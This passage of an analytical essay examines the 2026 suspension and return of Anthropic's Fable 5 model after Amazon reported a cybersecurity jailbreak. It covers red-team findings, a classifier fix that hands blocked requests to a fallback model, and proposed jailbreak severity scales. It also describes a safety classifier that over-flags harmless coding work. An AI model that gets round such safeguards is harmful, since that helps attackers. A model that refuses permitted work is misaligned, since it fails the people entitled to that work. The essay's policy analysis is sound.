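The government's feud with Anthropic began over a Pentagon contract, when Anthropic wanted to rule out using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner accepts that an export limit on AI models may sometimes be right, but asks whether "objective national security concerns" drove this one. An official with a grudge might have raised the alarm over a minor jailbreak as readily as a serious one, so the alarm alone is weak evidence of danger.

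Officials may also have known something they couldn't publish. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. The basis for that suspicion was unclear. If it was correct, it would show that the group found the technique worth using, but not that the technique gave them anything they didn't already have.

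Amazon's warning is good evidence that its researchers took their finding seriously, but much weaker evidence that they wanted anyone to withdraw the model. The warning looks like testimony against interest, because the shutdown hurt a company in which Amazon had invested billions. But Herrera and Nolan couldn't establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. If he didn't, he seemed to risk little by giving the warning.

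Anthropic had the most to lose, but its account became less favourable to itself over time. On 12 June it described a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it also disclosed the exploit. Anthropic said that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Washington think tank CNAS cites Anthropic's own documentation as showing that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

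Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic isn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic did choose her, and her views were already known. She had spent years helping to renegotiate an international agreement on export controls so that it would exempt defensive security work, so her opinion of the new controls was predictable and should carry little weight. Her description of the report deserves more weight, because Amazon and the government knew what the report contained and could have exposed a false account. Axios reported, according to Kahn, that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on what the report contains.

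CAISI's opinion would be the most valuable, because a branch of the Commerce Department had strong reason to look for faults in safeguards that the department had just declared inadequate. But Anthropic reports that opinion in one sentence, without test results or a quotation from CAISI. For now, readers have only Anthropic's account of what CAISI thinks, published on the day the company announced that its product was coming back.

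### Whether other models could do the same

Most of the dispute depends on whether a weaker model that is already available gives the same answers as the jailbroken Fable 5, which anyone with the right files could test. If it does, then d, the share of stopped attempts that succeed elsewhere, is close to 1, and the jailbreak adds almost nothing to what attackers can do.

Anthropic ran this test and reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also tried eight models on the one exploit, and all of them reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Kimi K2.7 matters most because it is an open-weight model that no government order can recall.

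This is strong evidence about the particular answers in Amazon's report, if Anthropic described its tests accurately. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the holes were easy to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jailbroken Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each find 95 percent of simple holes, but Fable 5 finds 40 percent of difficult ones and Opus 4.8 finds 5 percent. The two models would look equally good on a list of ten simple holes. On a list of 100 difficult ones, the jailbreak would give an attacker about 35 more than Opus 4.8 would.

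The government's case is strongest on what else a gap in the safeguards might expose. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models to be national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe any test on harder targets. Testers could settle the matter by testing the jailbroken Fable 5, Mythos 5, and the best publicly available model on difficult security holes that nobody has published. The officials would have been right to worry if the jailbroken Fable 5 scored close to Mythos 5, and Anthropic would have been right if it scored close to the public model.

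The outsiders who support Anthropic's comparison don't report having repeated it. The signatories of the open letter wrote that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi could review code in a similar way. Their opinion is some evidence because they use such models at work, but Moussouris says they hadn't read Amazon's report. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware in a demonstration. His example shows that older models can help with serious attacks, but not that they match Fable 5 on the same files. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but says this opinion rests on "very limited knowledge of the specifics".

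Amazon may have better evidence. Moussouris says its researchers gave the same tasks to Mythos and Opus, so their report could contain a comparison that Anthropic didn't run, but she doesn't give the results.

### A fix that hands the request to another model

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Poireault (2026) repeated this figure on 1 July in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, but it came from Anthropic, so the repetition adds no support. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore right that a fix would make the model less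 useful, but whether the fix is meaningful depends on what the classifier prevents.

The 99 percent figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much the testers varied their requests. Even a 1 percent chance per attempt may be enough for someone who can keep trying. Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Timm and colleagues ran their July test with the new classifier on, but it doesn't settle the matter because they weren't looking for narrow jailbreaks like Amazon's.

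When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, an attacker may get the same answer from the fallback model. Anthropic's two claims are therefore in tension. If other models are as good at these tasks, the new classifier prevents very little of what Amazon demonstrated. It would prevent a good deal only if the technique could also have revealed difficult vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 can't find.

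The classifier's value depends heavily on how many of the attackers it stops can get the same result elsewhere, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 attackers a year try the technique, each success does $100,000 of harm, and the classifier stops 99 percent of them. If 99 percent of those stopped get the same result elsewhere, the classifier averts about $1 million of harm. If it also diverts one in 2,000 of 100 million harmless coding requests, at a loss of $20 each, it costs $1 million, which cancels the benefit. If only 90 percent get the same result elsewhere, it averts about $9.9 million of harm and is clearly worth having.

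In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that defenders lose a lot because most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She gives no figures for these losses, and Anthropic gives none for the additional false alarms. The fallback to Opus 4.8 keeps the loss small for a programmer fixing a simple security hole, but a programmer with a difficult problem may lose a lot.

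### Whether the suspension backfired

The export controls were also a safeguard, a government-imposed access control, and critics said they did more harm than good. The signatories of the open letter wrote that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting holes, but also that the order would "pull the best capabilities away from defenders". These claims are in tension, because defenders could switch to other models as easily as attackers could if those models were just as good, and if Fable 5 was much better, attackers may have lost something too.

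Mythos 5 offers a way to resolve the tension. Vetted defenders had access to it and ordinary attackers didn't, so removing it hurt only the defenders. Their loss was limited, since Mythos 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic said that access to its other models would continue. The harm therefore depends on how much better Mythos 5 was than the next best tool.

Suppose 150 organisations each repair ten holes a week with Mythos 5 and eight with the next best model. Over the two weeks before the first organisations regained access to Mythos 5, 600 repairs would be delayed. If each delay did $5,000 of harm on average, the total would be $3 million, and the suspension would have backfired if it prevented less than that in harm by attackers. If, as Moussouris writes, foreign adversaries carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models, the suspension prevented almost none. She offers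 no data, however, and if the suspected Chinese-linked group was getting something from Fable 5 that it couldn't get elsewhere, interrupting a single serious attack could have prevented more harm than all the late repairs caused.

Defenders' own records could provide real numbers. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and made others wait, so an analyst could compare how many security holes each group repaired in the following weeks. The first group wasn't chosen at random, so the analyst would also need each group's figures from before 12 June. The analyst could then measure the harm by counting break-ins through holes that defenders repaired late. Evidence about attackers is harder to get. Other AI companies could check whether malicious use of their models rose while Fable 5 was away, which would suggest that attackers had switched to those models. Some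 break-ins aren't discovered for months, so an estimate made in the summer of 2026 would probably be too low.

The controls could also change how much developers block. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Nobody needs a jailbreak to get help from a model that answers openly, so a government that reacts to jailbreaks will act most harshly against the developers who block the most. Developers could try to avoid the next directive by blocking less. Moussouris instead expects US developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards so that the government doesn't single them out. Researchers could test these predictions by giving each company's models the same harmless and harmful requests before and after such an order.

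The dispute had some useful consequences. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, set up a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, and began creating a team to watch for these reports around the clock. It might have done some of this anyway, since it says it had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

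Mowshowitz disagrees with officials that there was a jailbreak, but he thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway. He also thinks the White House needs to be able to demand this and deserves some deference in an emergency. On 12 June officials couldn't know how far the technique reached. If they saw a 2 percent chance of a breach that would do $1 billion of harm, the expected loss was $20 million, which would justify ten days offline at a cost of $2 million a day. Running the same files through other models takes far less than ten days. If the result cut the chance to 0.2 percent, only one day offline would be justified. The argument supports a short pause for testing much better than it supports an 18-day suspension.

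### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic complained that developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, it published an early draft of a scale that it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
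- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or task the technique works on. If it works on a single hole, it scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models somebody who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

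The total gives a level from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, or if the jailbreak reveals a single devastating hole in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0, even if it is easy to use and widely known.

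Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, the jailbreak would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then. The same finding today would represent no capability gain, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

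On Anthropic's test results, Amazon's technique would also score zero and stop at level 0. Anthropic has therefore proposed a scale on which the jailbreak that led to the loss of its best public model hardly counts, and Techzine objects to its attempt to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a scale, but researchers studying open-weight models had already proposed comparing a model with existing tools in 2024. The concern is more about who makes the comparison, because a developer that tests only easy targets can honestly report a capability gain of zero for a technique that would score much higher on difficult ones.

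A moving baseline can also lower scores without making anyone safer. If one company releases a model that finds difficult security holes and protects it badly, the scores for jailbreaks that expose the same ability in every other company's models drop to zero. Using this baseline also means assuming that attackers will switch to the alternative, but some of those in the Cisco Talos logs kept working with familiar commercial tools. And because the scale doesn't measure harm to defenders, a developer can use a high score to decide to act quickly, but not to judge whether a particular fix would block too much honest work to be justified.

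CNAS proposes four axes of its own. Three resemble Anthropic's and cover how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people can obtain it. The fourth, "depth", is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also through a long task the model carries out on its own. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it, so that developers don't grade their own products.

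Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the scoring systems that security teams have used for ordinary software for two decades. CVSS, the best known, rates how severe a flaw is, and EPSS uses data on past attacks to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it. Jailbreak assessors have no comparable data, so their scores for weaponization and discoverability will rest mostly on judgement. They also need to hear about jailbreaks before they can score them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers lack effective ways to report jailbreaks, whereas Amazon's chief executive could speak to the Treasury secretary the same day.

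The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores nearly the same four qualities from 0 to 3 and gives capability gain the most influence over the final rating. The Forum says companies should handle a jailbreak rated zero through their usual policies, and that a zero doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that Anthropic helped to write the Forum's version. Since Anthropic co-founded the Forum, the release of a similar scale isn't an independent endorsement of the first one. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.
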